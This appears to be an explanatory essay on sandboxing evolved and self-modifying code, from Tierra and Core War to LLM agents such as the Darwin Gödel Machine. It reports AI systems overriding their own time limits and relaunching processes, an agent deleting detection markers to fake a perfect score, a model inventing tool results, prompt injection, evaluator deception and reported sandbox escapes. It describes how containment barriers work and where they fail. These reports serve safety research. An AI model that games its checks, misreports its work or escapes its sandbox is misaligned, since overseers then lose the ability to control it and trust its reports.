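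Eugene Spafford, who had analyzed the Internet Worm, wrote about the danger of self-copying code on real machines. In *Computer Viruses* (1991), published in the same conference volume as Ray's early paper on Tierra, he asked whether viruses were a form of artificial life. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), he concluded that they were not alive and called true viruses "inherently unethical and dangerous". They run without the owner's consent, and nobody can recall them. Even viruses meant to be benign do damage through bugs and unexpected interactions, and some of those in circulation had begun as harmless experiments that "got away". He compared such research to experimenting with smallpox or anthrax.

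Spafford did not want to end the research, but he thought it needed fail-safe methods. One possibility was a computing environment so different from every existing computer that a virus could not function outside it. His example was Core War, a 1984 game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Ray made the same argument when he said that an organism is only data on any real machine, but Spafford was more cautious, offering it as one approach to a problem he called "a major research topic in itself".

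In his paper, Spafford also objected to one of Ray's comparisons. Ray had likened an organism outside Tierra to the numbers in a spreadsheet, which do not start copying themselves. Spafford agreed that pure data cannot spread a virus, but pointed out that application programs sometimes carry out commands in spreadsheet or text files, and such files can then spread one. He also argued that the computer does the copying, not the virus, just as the blueprints for a photocopier produce nothing until somebody follows them.

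Spafford was less worried than Ray about evolution. He thought that a virus able to evolve new functions would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected. Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor evolved readily, but only because Ray had built a forgiving language and an interpreter to support it. Spafford also did not count viruses that altered their own appearance as evolving, because a programmer had determined how they could vary. He probably would not have counted the inherited disguises of Mark Ludwig's viruses as evolution either.

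### Evolving native code

Peter Nordin removed the interpreter because it was slow. In *A Compiling Genetic Programming System that Directly Manipulates the Machine Code* (1994), he evolved binary instructions that the real processor executed directly. In one experiment, the system evolved a program that classified Swedish words as nouns or non-nouns by their spelling. The system performed about as well as a neural network and trained more than 200 times faster.

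Nordin's patent, *Computer implemented machine learning method and system*, explains how this works. A controlling program written in an ordinary language, such as C, stores each evolved program as a list of whole numbers. On the Sun computers where Nordin did most of the development, every machine instruction was 32 bits long, so one number could represent one instruction. The controlling program mutates an evolved program by treating the list as data and changing some of the numbers. To test the evolved program, it has the processor execute the same list as code. It then scores the result and treats the list as data again.

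Nordin's system deliberately had the processor execute evolved code in every test, whereas in Tierra only a serious fault could have made the processor execute an organism's bytes. To keep the evolved code under control, Nordin's system restricted mutation so that it could produce only valid instructions and could not alter the beginning or end of each program or the instruction that returned to the controlling program. Without that return instruction, the processor might have gone on to execute whatever bytes came next in memory.

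The protection depended on which instructions the designer allowed, because a valid instruction could still do harm. An instruction that adds two numbers inside the processor affects nothing else, but one that can store a number anywhere in memory might overwrite the controlling program.

Nordin's programs also lacked the ability to copy themselves, the one that worried Ray and Spafford most. The controlling program selected which ones to copy based on their scores, so a program that classified words well had descendants whether or not it could spread to another computer.

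Kühling, Wolff and Nordin (2002) then removed the restrictions on mutation in *Brute-Force Approach to Automatic Induction of Machine Code on CISC Architectures*. Researchers had usually imposed them because machine code is brittle, which was also one of Ray's reasons for inventing a language. Kühling and colleagues let mutation alter the binary code blindly, so evolved programs could use any instruction the processor offered. They enclosed the evolved code and caught the errors it caused, relying on modern processors to detect faulty programs and report them to the operating system.

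Catching errors prevents many crashes, but it doesn't stop a correctly formed request to delete a file, because that isn't an error. The processor will carry out the request unless the enclosure blocks it separately.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case of this kind. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scored each candidate on how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring program then gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. In another project, the experimenters limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

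If nothing in the experiment forbade programs to delete files, the evolved program did harm by permitted means rather than escaping. It still destroyed files outside itself that the experimenters needed. An organism in the original Tierra could not have done this because its language had no instruction for opening or deleting files.

Researchers have also evolved code for a virtual machine that people already used for other purposes. In *Genetic Programming in the Wild*, Orlov and Sipper evolved Java bytecode, the instructions that the Java virtual machine executes. When their system combined parts of two programs, it checked that the parts were compatible so that the result would be a correct program. They also modified the bytecode to prevent endless loops and recursion. These measures keep evolution productive, but the evolved programs can still run on any computer with Java installed.

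Langdon (2025) used automated search to speed up a C++ interpreter for one of Nordin's systems. In a few hours, the search reliably made the code about 2 per cent faster. Ray's argument relied on an interpreter that never changed, but Langdon's search changed the interpreter itself, so the interpreter could not serve as a fixed barrier. Langdon instead used mprotect, a Linux function that controls which areas of memory a program may read, write or execute, but not its access to files or the network.

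### A real instruction set inside an emulator

*Computational Life* returned to simulated machines but made no safety argument. Its main experiments use an extension of Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands. To create what they called a "self-contained universe", the researchers replaced the input and output commands with ones that copy data from one place to another, so the programs could interact only with one another. This also contains the programs well, since a language without input or output gives them no permitted way to affect anything outside.

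Each run began with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The system repeatedly joined programs in pairs, ran the combined code, and separated them again. In 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Leaving out a handwritten ancestor therefore does not guarantee that self-replication won't arise.

Another experiment ran its programs in a software emulator of the Z80, a real processor. The programs were 16 bytes long, so a joined pair occupied 32 bytes. Random code might request any memory address, so the emulator divided the address by 32 and used the remainder. For example, a request for address 1,000 went to address 8. Like Tierra's nearest-address rule, this made every request legal.

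Self-copying programs appeared here too, and more capable ones later replaced them. The early ones copied themselves using the stack, a temporary storage area that the emulator placed at the end of the 32 bytes. Many of their successors used the Z80's instructions for copying blocks of memory.

This experiment separates two parts of Ray's argument. A real Z80 could execute these programs, so they were not "only data" on every real machine. But the emulator confined them as fully as it would have confined programs in an invented language, because it carried out every instruction and determined which memory each one could reach. An invented language adds protection if someone copies an organism to another computer, but during the experiment the interpreter contains the organisms. *Computational Life* uses a fixed interpreter, as *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*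 (2026) notes when comparing the experiment with Nils Barricelli's earlier numerical organisms.

The Z80 results also partly weaken Ray's suggestion that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve. The emulator made every address valid and restarted after 256 steps, while an ordinary computer would tolerate far fewer errors. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no self-copying programs appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. This fits the earlier estimate that blind mutation is very unlikely to produce a long, precise sequence when partial versions give no advantage.

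### Language models and Core War

Three decades after Spafford gave Core War as an example of a safe environment, an experiment with language models used it. Core War programs, called warriors, share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells, each containing one instruction. They take turns executing instructions and try to make their opponents crash, for example by placing a halting instruction where an opponent will run it.

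In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to write new warriors or improve existing ones. They gave it a short manual for Redcode, the language of Core War. The system tested the results in simulated battles and kept the best warrior of each behavioral type. In the full version of the experiment, each round evolved a warrior to defeat the winners of all previous rounds.

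Kumar and colleagues write that Core War's programs run on an artificial machine with an artificial language, "making it impossible for any ...". Ray gave the same reason for safety in the 1990s. Kumar and colleagues call this isolation "a necessary layer of safety", which is more modest than Ray's "absolute security". But both "impossible" and "absolute security" depend on the unstated condition that the simulator handles every program as designed.

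The process that generates the programs is much more capable than Tierra's random mutation. Warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt defeated, on average, only 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written warriors. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of the 294. Together, the evolved warriors defeated 89.1 per cent of the human-written ones, though a typical evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent. Warriors trained against a growing set of opponents did better against unfamiliar ones.

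The search rewarded warriors for winning battles, so it put little selection pressure on them to attack the host or escape. But it could have rewarded warriors that won by exploiting a fault in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe something similar in a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas, in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. An evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their records of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, and crashed. Core War's fixed memory rules out that trick, but other simulator faults could have similar effects.

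As in Tierra, safety had to come from limits on what any program could do, because reading a warrior's code was not a reliable way to predict its behaviour. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a numerical summary of an evolved warrior's code, how many human-written warriors it could defeat or tie with. The best version explained about 46 per cent of the variation. Small changes in the code could greatly alter a battle, and the comments the language model wrote in the code were not always accurate.

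Those limits come from Core War, not the search method. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same method could find real cybersecurity exploits and defenses. An exploit for real software has to work on that software, so an artificial language could not provide the isolation in that case.

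## How do open-ended AI researchers contain their systems today?

Researchers in open-ended AI now evolve programs in ordinary languages such as Python, rather than in an invented language like Tierran, because the programs have to work with real software. They typically run these programs in containers, with limits on time, memory and network access. A container separates a program's files and processes from the host's, but the program still shares the host's operating system.

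### From simulated walkers to shell commands

Open-ended searches are designed to keep producing new and varied results instead of reaching one fixed goal. For a long time, their products could rarely act outside a simulator. POET, a system that Rui Wang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolved obstacle courses together with agents that learned to cross them. Each agent was a neural network that received measurements of a simulated two-legged walker's body and the terrain, and returned a few numbers that set the forces at the walker's joints. An agent might find a bizarre way to walk or exploit a mistake in the simulated physics, but none of its outputs could delete a file or open a network connection. The simulator therefore contained POET's agents much as the interpreter contained Tierra's organisms.

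Language models changed this because they can write code. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the better programs become starting points for further changes. Other systems also evolve the program that proposes the changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several, including Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and SICA, a coding agent that edits its entire Python codebase.

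Python programs normally run through an interpreter too, but they can delete files, contact other computers and start almost any program on the host. Many of the new agents can also issue shell commands, the typed instructions people use to operate a Unix computer. The interpreter no longer contains programs well, so researchers have to put another barrier around it.

### What the 2019 and 2020 papers said about danger

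*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a system that learns to produce general AI with little hand design. It would design neural networks and their learning methods, and create environments to train them in. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that this approach was more likely than conventional research to produce general AI first.

Clune warned that an AI-generating algorithm is "by definition, attempting to create a runaway process" that leads to intelligence superior to ours. The right ingredients might come together suddenly, so a scientist could start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find that it had worked. The resulting AI would be hard to understand, and its values might be bad. For example, if researchers imitated the competition in nature, they might produce an AI that was violent or deceptive because those traits helped it win.

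Clune called for more safety research and said that every scientist in the field must take precautions. The paper's safety section does not propose a method of containment. Elsewhere, Clune expected the AI to learn in simulated worlds, which would have limited what it could do during training. But the paper also suggests giving internet access to the program that generates environments, so that it could build tasks from videos and textbooks.

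A year later, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether anyone can control a search without destroying its creativity. They distinguished what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In Tierra, for example, Ray wanted complex organisms, but the system rewarded only survival and reproduction. The experimenter's influence is indirect, more like regulating an economy than designing a product. Ecoffet and colleagues compared it with interventions in real ecosystems, such as the release of cane toads in Australia, which caused great damage without controlling the pest they were meant to eat.

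One of their research proposals comes close to containment. It calls for a search that finds good solutions without ever testing a catastrophic one. They suggested that researchers start with a simple version of this problem, in which the search must find many new behaviors without testing any that crash into a wall. They also mentioned having people intervene to stop a harmful agent. But they offered "few confident recommendations" and no advice on sandboxing.

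The omission follows from how they saw the risk. They expected most near-term failures to occur when an agent moved from simulation to the real world, because running the search itself in the real world was too expensive. That was reasonable for robots, but evolved code has no such later step. The only way to test a program is to run it, so it runs on a real computer from the first test. Ray had written more about containing his organisms, though they could do far less than these programs.

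### The AI Scientist's runaway processes

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, uses language models to propose research ideas, write and run experiments, and write papers on the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the first version had "minimal direct sandboxing" and describes several incidents, which are early examples of what can happen when model-written code runs with little containment.

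In one run, the system added code that made an experiment relaunch itself, and the number of Python processes grew out of control until a person intervened. In another run, the system changed an experiment to save its progress after every training step, which used nearly a terabyte of storage.

When an experiment took too long, the system also sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. A time limit is of little use if the program it restricts can change it. Askenazi's self-destructing organisms had shown the same weakness in Tierra.

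In each of these incidents, the code used operations that its environment allowed, and the damage was to the experimenters' own computers, so none was an escape. Sakana's researchers recommended running the system in a container, limiting its storage, and blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. They also noted that the lack of guardrails had some benefits, since every successful run had found and fixed an error without help.

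Later versions of the system still need network access. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes one whose model searches Semantic Scholar and the web so that it can discard ideas that resemble existing work. That version wrote a paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection on digital evolution, contains 26 anecdotes about the work of more than 100 researchers. In some, an AI system broke the intended constraints of its training environment and did things its developers had thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

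### How a sandbox separates code from the host

To read a disk or send a message, a program has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests and which requests are allowed.

If an evolved program in a container tries to delete `/data/results.txt`, a file on the host, the host's kernel handles the request but looks only among the container's files. It finds no file with that name and returns an error. The kernel can also cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the container uses. Docker is the best-known tool for setting up containers. Containers start quickly and run at nearly full speed, but a fault in the shared kernel could let a program escape.

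A hardened container gives the program fewer ways to reach such a fault. The experimenters can run the program as an ordinary user instead of an administrator, and have the kernel refuse any type of request the program does not need. Google's gVisor goes further by placing a second program between the container and the kernel. This second program handles most requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host.

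A small virtual machine has its own kernel, which receives the request to delete the file and looks for that file on an imitation disk. The host stores this disk as one large file. The real processor executes most of the evolved code directly, while a monitor keeps control of sensitive operations, as Popek and Goldberg described in 1974. One such monitor, Amazon's Firecracker, imitates only a few simple devices, which leaves fewer places for the faults that Ormandy and others found in imitation hardware.

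| Arrangement | What the evolved code shares with the host | Where a fault could allow escape |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra's interpreter | The processor and the memory of the Tierra program | The interpreter's routines |
| Container | The processor and the kernel | The kernel's handling of any permitted request |
| Hardened container | The processor and a smaller part of the kernel | The remaining requests, or the program that filters them |
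| Small virtual machine | The processor | The monitor and its imitation devices |

A sandbox does not protect what experimenters put inside it. A container would have protected the rest of the computer from GenProg's evolved programs, but a program could still have deleted the answer files if they had been in the container too.

### Why the sandbox needs a network link

The strongest language models usually run on their developers' servers, and customers reach them over the internet. An agent that uses such a model has to contact it at every step, so it cannot work in a sandbox with no network connection.

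One way around this is to let the sandbox contact only the model's server. Another is to relay the messages through a separate program outside the sandbox, which keeps the password for the model account away from the evolved code. A third is to keep the agent outside and send only its finished code into the sandbox, where the code can run without a network. This is the most restrictive arrangement, but it protects the host only from the finished code, so an agent that is itself evolving needs a sandbox too.

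Even a narrow link can carry information out, because an agent can include any text in its message to the model. This is another instance of Lampson's confinement problem, in which a program can misuse a channel it legitimately needs.

Agents that write software often need to install packages. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying system from 2025, receive a message saying that the shell tool has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror, a separate copy of the public collections. The sandbox's settings have to enforce this restriction, because the message only informs the model.

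### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The title of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the researchers tested each change instead and kept an archive of working versions, from which the system could branch in many directions.

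Each agent is a Python program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do and carries out the answer. The program evolves, including its instructions to the model, its tools and the order of its steps, but the model never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

One turn of the loop works as follows:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. The agents cannot edit this program.
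2. OpenAI's o1 model reads a record of the parent's work on a task that it failed and proposes one general improvement. The researchers wrote the instructions for this step, and the agents cannot change them.
3. The parent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds the improvement to its own code and so produces a new agent. This happens in a sandbox, under a time limit.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough. It also works in a sandbox under a time limit, and fixed tests mark its answers.
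5. The fixed program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

The rule for picking parents favors agents that have high scores and few working offspring. Each agent's chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40 per cent and has no offspring gets about 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the second agent. The weaker agent might have a feature that becomes useful only after further changes.

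Like Nordin's evolved programs, these agents do not copy themselves, so an agent would gain nothing in this selection by spreading to another computer.

o1 is instructed not to propose loops that can run forever, because the agent might get stuck. This instruction is only a request, but the time limit is enforced and ends the run if an agent contains such a loop anyway.

### What the system achieved, and who checked it

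In the 2025 experiments, 80 iterations raised the share of tasks solved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real repair tasks from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had gained more precise editing tools, and they made several attempts at a task, using a model to choose the best. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues always used the original agent to make the changes, SWE-bench performance reached only 39.0%, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving themselves.

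About 51 per cent of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. That is a high survival rate compared with that of programs whose machine code is changed at random, probably because the model could read the code and a record of what had gone wrong.

The paper's summary lists "human oversight" among the safety precautions. People monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and they inspected logs by hand for signs that agents had memorized the answers to test cases, but found none. Nobody had to approve a change before it ran, and an appendix states that the system evaluates its modifications "without any human intervention". The archive records each agent's ancestry, so researchers can trace a harmful change and return to an earlier version, but only after the changed agent has run.

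Having a person approve each change in advance might have been feasible. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, cost about $22,000, and produced fewer than six agents a day. A person could probably have read that many changes, though they could not always have told from reading a change what it would do.

### How its researchers argued that it was safe

Zhang, Hu and colleagues worried mainly that the system might improve its scores while becoming less safe. A change that helps on a benchmark could also introduce a security flaw, and later generations could make the problem worse. The code might also become too complicated for people to understand.

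The researchers describe their sandboxes as isolated environments that limit the agents' ability to affect the host. Their ethics statement adds that the agents had limited network access and "no ability to modify the host environment". Neither passage names the type of sandbox or explains which network connections it allowed. The researchers also restricted self-modification to the agents' Python code, but the ethics statement includes "evaluation harnesses", the programs that run the tests, in what agents were allowed to modify, so it is unclear how much of the testing software an agent could alter.

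The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents. In a separate experiment, however, one agent gamed its score inside the sandbox without solving the assigned problem.

They argue that their work was safe partly because of the sandbox and partly because the models available at the time were limited. In an appendix, they write that they are confident their work "was never unsafe" but that scaled-up versions could be. They also suggest building a component that agents cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

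### Sandboxes in later systems

Later papers describe their sandboxes in more detail. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) presents an automated research system that creates a new Docker container for each experiment and deletes it afterward. The code runs as an ordinary user, with 8 gigabytes of memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes. By default, the network is on while the system installs software and downloads data, and off while the experiment runs. Before running a program, the system also checks its code and rejects it if it imports networking tools or calls certain functions, such as those that issue shell commands. Such checks can miss a forbidden operation that the code reaches indirectly, so the container is still necessary.

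*MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant with stricter isolation for Python code. The code runs in a sandbox without network access, where it can write only to one temporary directory and cannot install packages. The system also caps its memory, processes and running time. The sandbox starts before the code imports anything, because importing a Python module runs some of that module's code. A fixed rule, not the model, determines which code goes into the sandbox, since a model might choose the least burdensome check.

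*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that run studies with human participants, and shows a way to avoid the AI Scientist's trouble with time limits. The coding agent can adjust how long its code may run, up to a ceiling it cannot raise. The system also limits storage. It installs packages in "isolated virtual environments", which are Python virtual environments, not virtual machines. They keep different versions of packages apart but do not stop code from reading the user's other files.

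*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes the closest successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new system combines the agent that performs tasks and the agent that makes modifications into one program, which can edit both parts. It removes the earlier system's fixed instructions for proposing improvements, so the agents can also change how they look for improvements. On a test of predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, the system's accuracy rose from zero to 71 per cent, partly because the first agent had not given its answers in the required format.

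This system runs generated code in Docker containers with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks. The researchers limit time, memory and computing power, and publish logs of the prompts, tool calls and code changes.

| System | What runs in the sandbox | Separation from the host | Network access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist* (2024) | Little direct sandboxing | Minimal; researchers recommended a container | Researchers recommended blocking all but Semantic Scholar | Time; researchers recommended a storage limit |
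| *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) | Agents, including their self-modification | Isolated sandboxes | Limited | Time and other resources |
| *Hyperagents* (2026) | Code that agents generate | Docker containers, restricted workspace | No general outside access | Time, memory, computing power |
| *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) | Experiment code | New Docker container each time, ordinary user | Off during experiments by default | Time, memory |
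| *MuninAI* (2026) | Python code | Read-only files, one temporary directory | None | Time, memory, processes |

These are descriptions of designs, not results of the kind of testing Shimomura recommended. The safety discussions in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* report no attempt to break out of the sandbox. The lack of reported escapes is therefore weak evidence that these systems' sandboxes are secure, as it was for Tierra.

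### Moving the fixed boundary

In *Hyperagents*, the agents can rewrite their tools, memory and methods of self-improvement. The language model, the tasks, the program that scores the answers and the total number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that this keeps the runs comparable, prevents agents from gaming the evaluation and helps ensure safety.

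The researchers also want their systems to be able to edit more of themselves. They write that every system has some part it cannot edit, but that future versions could edit the evaluation, the execution environment and eventually the hardware. The execution environment includes the sandbox, so the system could eventually modify its own barrier, which Tierra's organisms could not do. The researchers make these changes conditional on working out sufficient safety measures, and they warn that current safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as systems grow more capable.

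The researchers have already taken one small step by letting the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents started with random choice and devised rules that balanced high scores against unexplored options. Average test performance was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that letting the agents control parent selection improved on the fixed design.

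## Does the Tierra argument hold for AI that writes ordinary code?

Most of the Tierra argument does not hold for AI that writes ordinary code. Ray's argument relied on a language invented for the experiment and a fixed program that carried out every instruction. AI systems that write Python or shell commands don't use such a language, and the text they produce can influence the language models and people who read it. Researchers can still confine ordinary code with barriers and limits that the code cannot change.

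| Ray's premise | Did it hold for Tierra? | Does it hold for AI that writes ordinary code? |
|---|---|---|
| The code is meaningless outside | Yes, on any computer that did not run Tierra | No. A Python program works wherever Python does |
| The interpreter carries out every action | Yes, but some of its routines had faults | Partly. A barrier can check every request for a file or a connection, but it has to allow many more kinds |
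| The interpreter does not evolve | Yes | Usually, if the agents cannot edit the sandbox or the scoring program |
| Messages are inert | Yes, in transit | No, if a language model or a person reads them |
| The network is closed | Only if every machine that contacted a node was honest | Sometimes. Researchers can cut the connection if the task allows it |
| Each organism's traffic is capped | No. Mutants and faults congested real networks | Yes, if a program outside the sandbox enforces the cap |

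### Code that runs anywhere

By Ray's first premise, an organism that left Tierra could not run, so Tierra had a second safeguard. A Python program that leaves its sandbox can run on any computer with Python installed, so containment depends entirely on the sandbox.

Evolved agents have a weak version of Ray's protection. Without access to a language model, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot decide what to do, much as an organism cannot do anything without Tierra. But any ordinary commands in its code still work, and it is not tied to one model. Zhang and colleagues evolved their best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then ran it with two other models. It solved 33.0% of the tasks with o3-mini, compared with 23.0% for the original agent, and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the original.

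Ray also gave Tierra away, so anyone could run its organisms. The interpreter confined them on any computer, but an agent that calls a language model runs its code outside the model, so the model does not confine it.

### What the barrier has to check

The designer of an invented language chooses which operations to add, so if Ray forgot one, Tierra's organisms lacked that ability. Python can already do almost everything, so the designer of a sandbox has to remove abilities, and the program keeps any that the designer forgets to block.

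The better sandboxes reduce this difference by blocking most access from the start. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own code. Each attempt runs in a new container with the network off by default and a read-only main file system. The system never puts passwords, scoring programs or private test questions in the container, so even an agent that controlled the whole container would not have them. The paper's principle is that containment must not "rely on the model's cooperation". Ray's interpreter met the same standard because it treated every organism alike, whatever it had evolved to do.

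A barrier of this kind checks each request separately and cannot detect the combined effect of a series of allowed requests. A coding agent must be able to edit and delete files in the project it is working on, so the sandbox may be unable to distinguish a careful repair from changes that wreck the project. Tierra had the same limitation, but its organisms' permitted operations could do little to outsiders beyond congesting the network.

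### A fixed scorer that relied on evolving code

*Infinity Machine* also preserves Ray's third premise, that evolution cannot alter the controlling program. The system rejects any self-modification that changes even one byte of a protected file. But a fixed program can still fail if it relies on information from the evolving code, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiments showed.

In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted this as an imitated tool call. The researchers hid the scoring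 program from the agents and instructed them not to change the markers.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the scoring program checked for, so the model's invented results went undetected. The next best agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the scoring program, so hiding it reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

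The scoring program had not changed and had run exactly as written. This trick would not have worked on Tierra's interpreter, which carried out each instruction itself and so did not rely on an organism's report of what had happened. *Infinity Machine* also ignores the agent's report of what it ran, and scores solutions in a separate sandbox.

The fixed part of these systems may also shrink. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new language models. In *Infinity Machine*, the system can already propose new scoring methods. A person normally has to approve them, but in autonomous mode three checks replace that approval: a trial on cases with known answers, an audit for ways to cheat, and an independent re-check of the final result. A bad scoring method can therefore be adopted if the checks miss it, whereas Tierra's organisms could not change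 the rules at all.

### Text is not inert

Ray's e-mail comparison in *Containment* considers the network but not the person reading the message. He was right that a malicious message usually passes through the mail system without damaging it. But a message that persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice does harm even when every mail program works correctly. Ray could ignore this risk because nobody had to read an organism's messages and act on them.

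Language models do read and act on messages. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, the text a model receives. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model is only supposed to read, such as a web page it has to summarize.

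*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes the mixing of data with commands in language models as a new case of an old mistake. Buffer overflows, like the one the Internet Worm used against the finger program, are another case. Older telephone networks had the same problem because they carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller could send a command by whistling. Telephone engineers solved this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Developers who use language models have no such channel, because commands and data reach the model in a single text.

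An evolutionary search may pass text that resembles an instruction from one generation to the next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one model reads a record of the parent agent's work and proposes the next change. If the record contained such text, the model might follow it, and the effect might carry into the next agent's code. Zhang and colleagues report no such case. It could happen without an escape, because the record travels by a permitted route. Blocking that route would deprive the search of the feedback it depends on.

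People are even harder to leave out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by its effect on an observer. They write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products, and E for the average. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

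- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose a researcher studies the first 10 programs from a search, then predicts program 20 with an error of 3 and program 50 with an error of 5. The later program is harder to predict, as novelty requires. After studying the first 40, the researcher predicts program 50 with an error of only 2, as learnability requires. A television showing random static fails the test because an observer who has learned that it is random has nothing more to discover.

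On this definition, the products of a search have to change what somebody knows. A search that showed its results to nobody would be perfectly contained but have no value. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adds that systems built on language models may learn to mislead the people who evaluate them, since a persuasive wrong answer can earn as much reward as a right one. A sandbox cannot prevent this, because it allows the system to show people its answers.

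### Networks and budgets

Researchers can satisfy Ray's fifth premise, the closed network, better than Ray could. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes self-improving coding agents that ran in containers without network access and could read the host's files but not change them. Tierra's organisms needed the internet because migration was the purpose of the experiment. A coding exercise usually needs it only to reach the language model.

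Limits on resources have also improved. Ray planned to limit each organism's messages, which would not have limited the total. *Infinity Machine* has one spending limit for each agent's run and another for the whole session. Once a run's cost reaches its limit, the system stops the agent before its next call to the language model, so the run can exceed the limit by no more than the cost of one call. For example, if an agent with a $5 limit has spent $4.90 and its next call costs 40 cents, the run ends at $5.30. A thousand such runs could still cost more than $5,000, but the system starts no new agents once the session budget is spent.

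These limits do not depend on what the agents evolve to do. For example, they would have stopped the first AI Scientist's relaunching processes if each process had needed to call a paid model. But the limits only track spending, and an inexpensive action can still do great harm.

### A much stronger searcher

Tierra might have been safe even with a faulty interpreter, because blind mutation had practically no chance of producing a long, exact attack. A language model, however, has learned from human-written code and can use error messages to revise its attempts. It does not need thousands of generations to assemble an attack that a programmer could write directly.

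Zhang and colleagues based their argument that the Darwin Gödel Machine was safe partly on the limits of the models then available. That was reasonable for the models they used, but this part of the argument stops holding as models improve.

The Tierra argument has already weakened considerably for AI that writes ordinary code. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

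Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that models it was testing in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the kind of escape that Ray said could not happen, except that it did not involve an evolutionary search.

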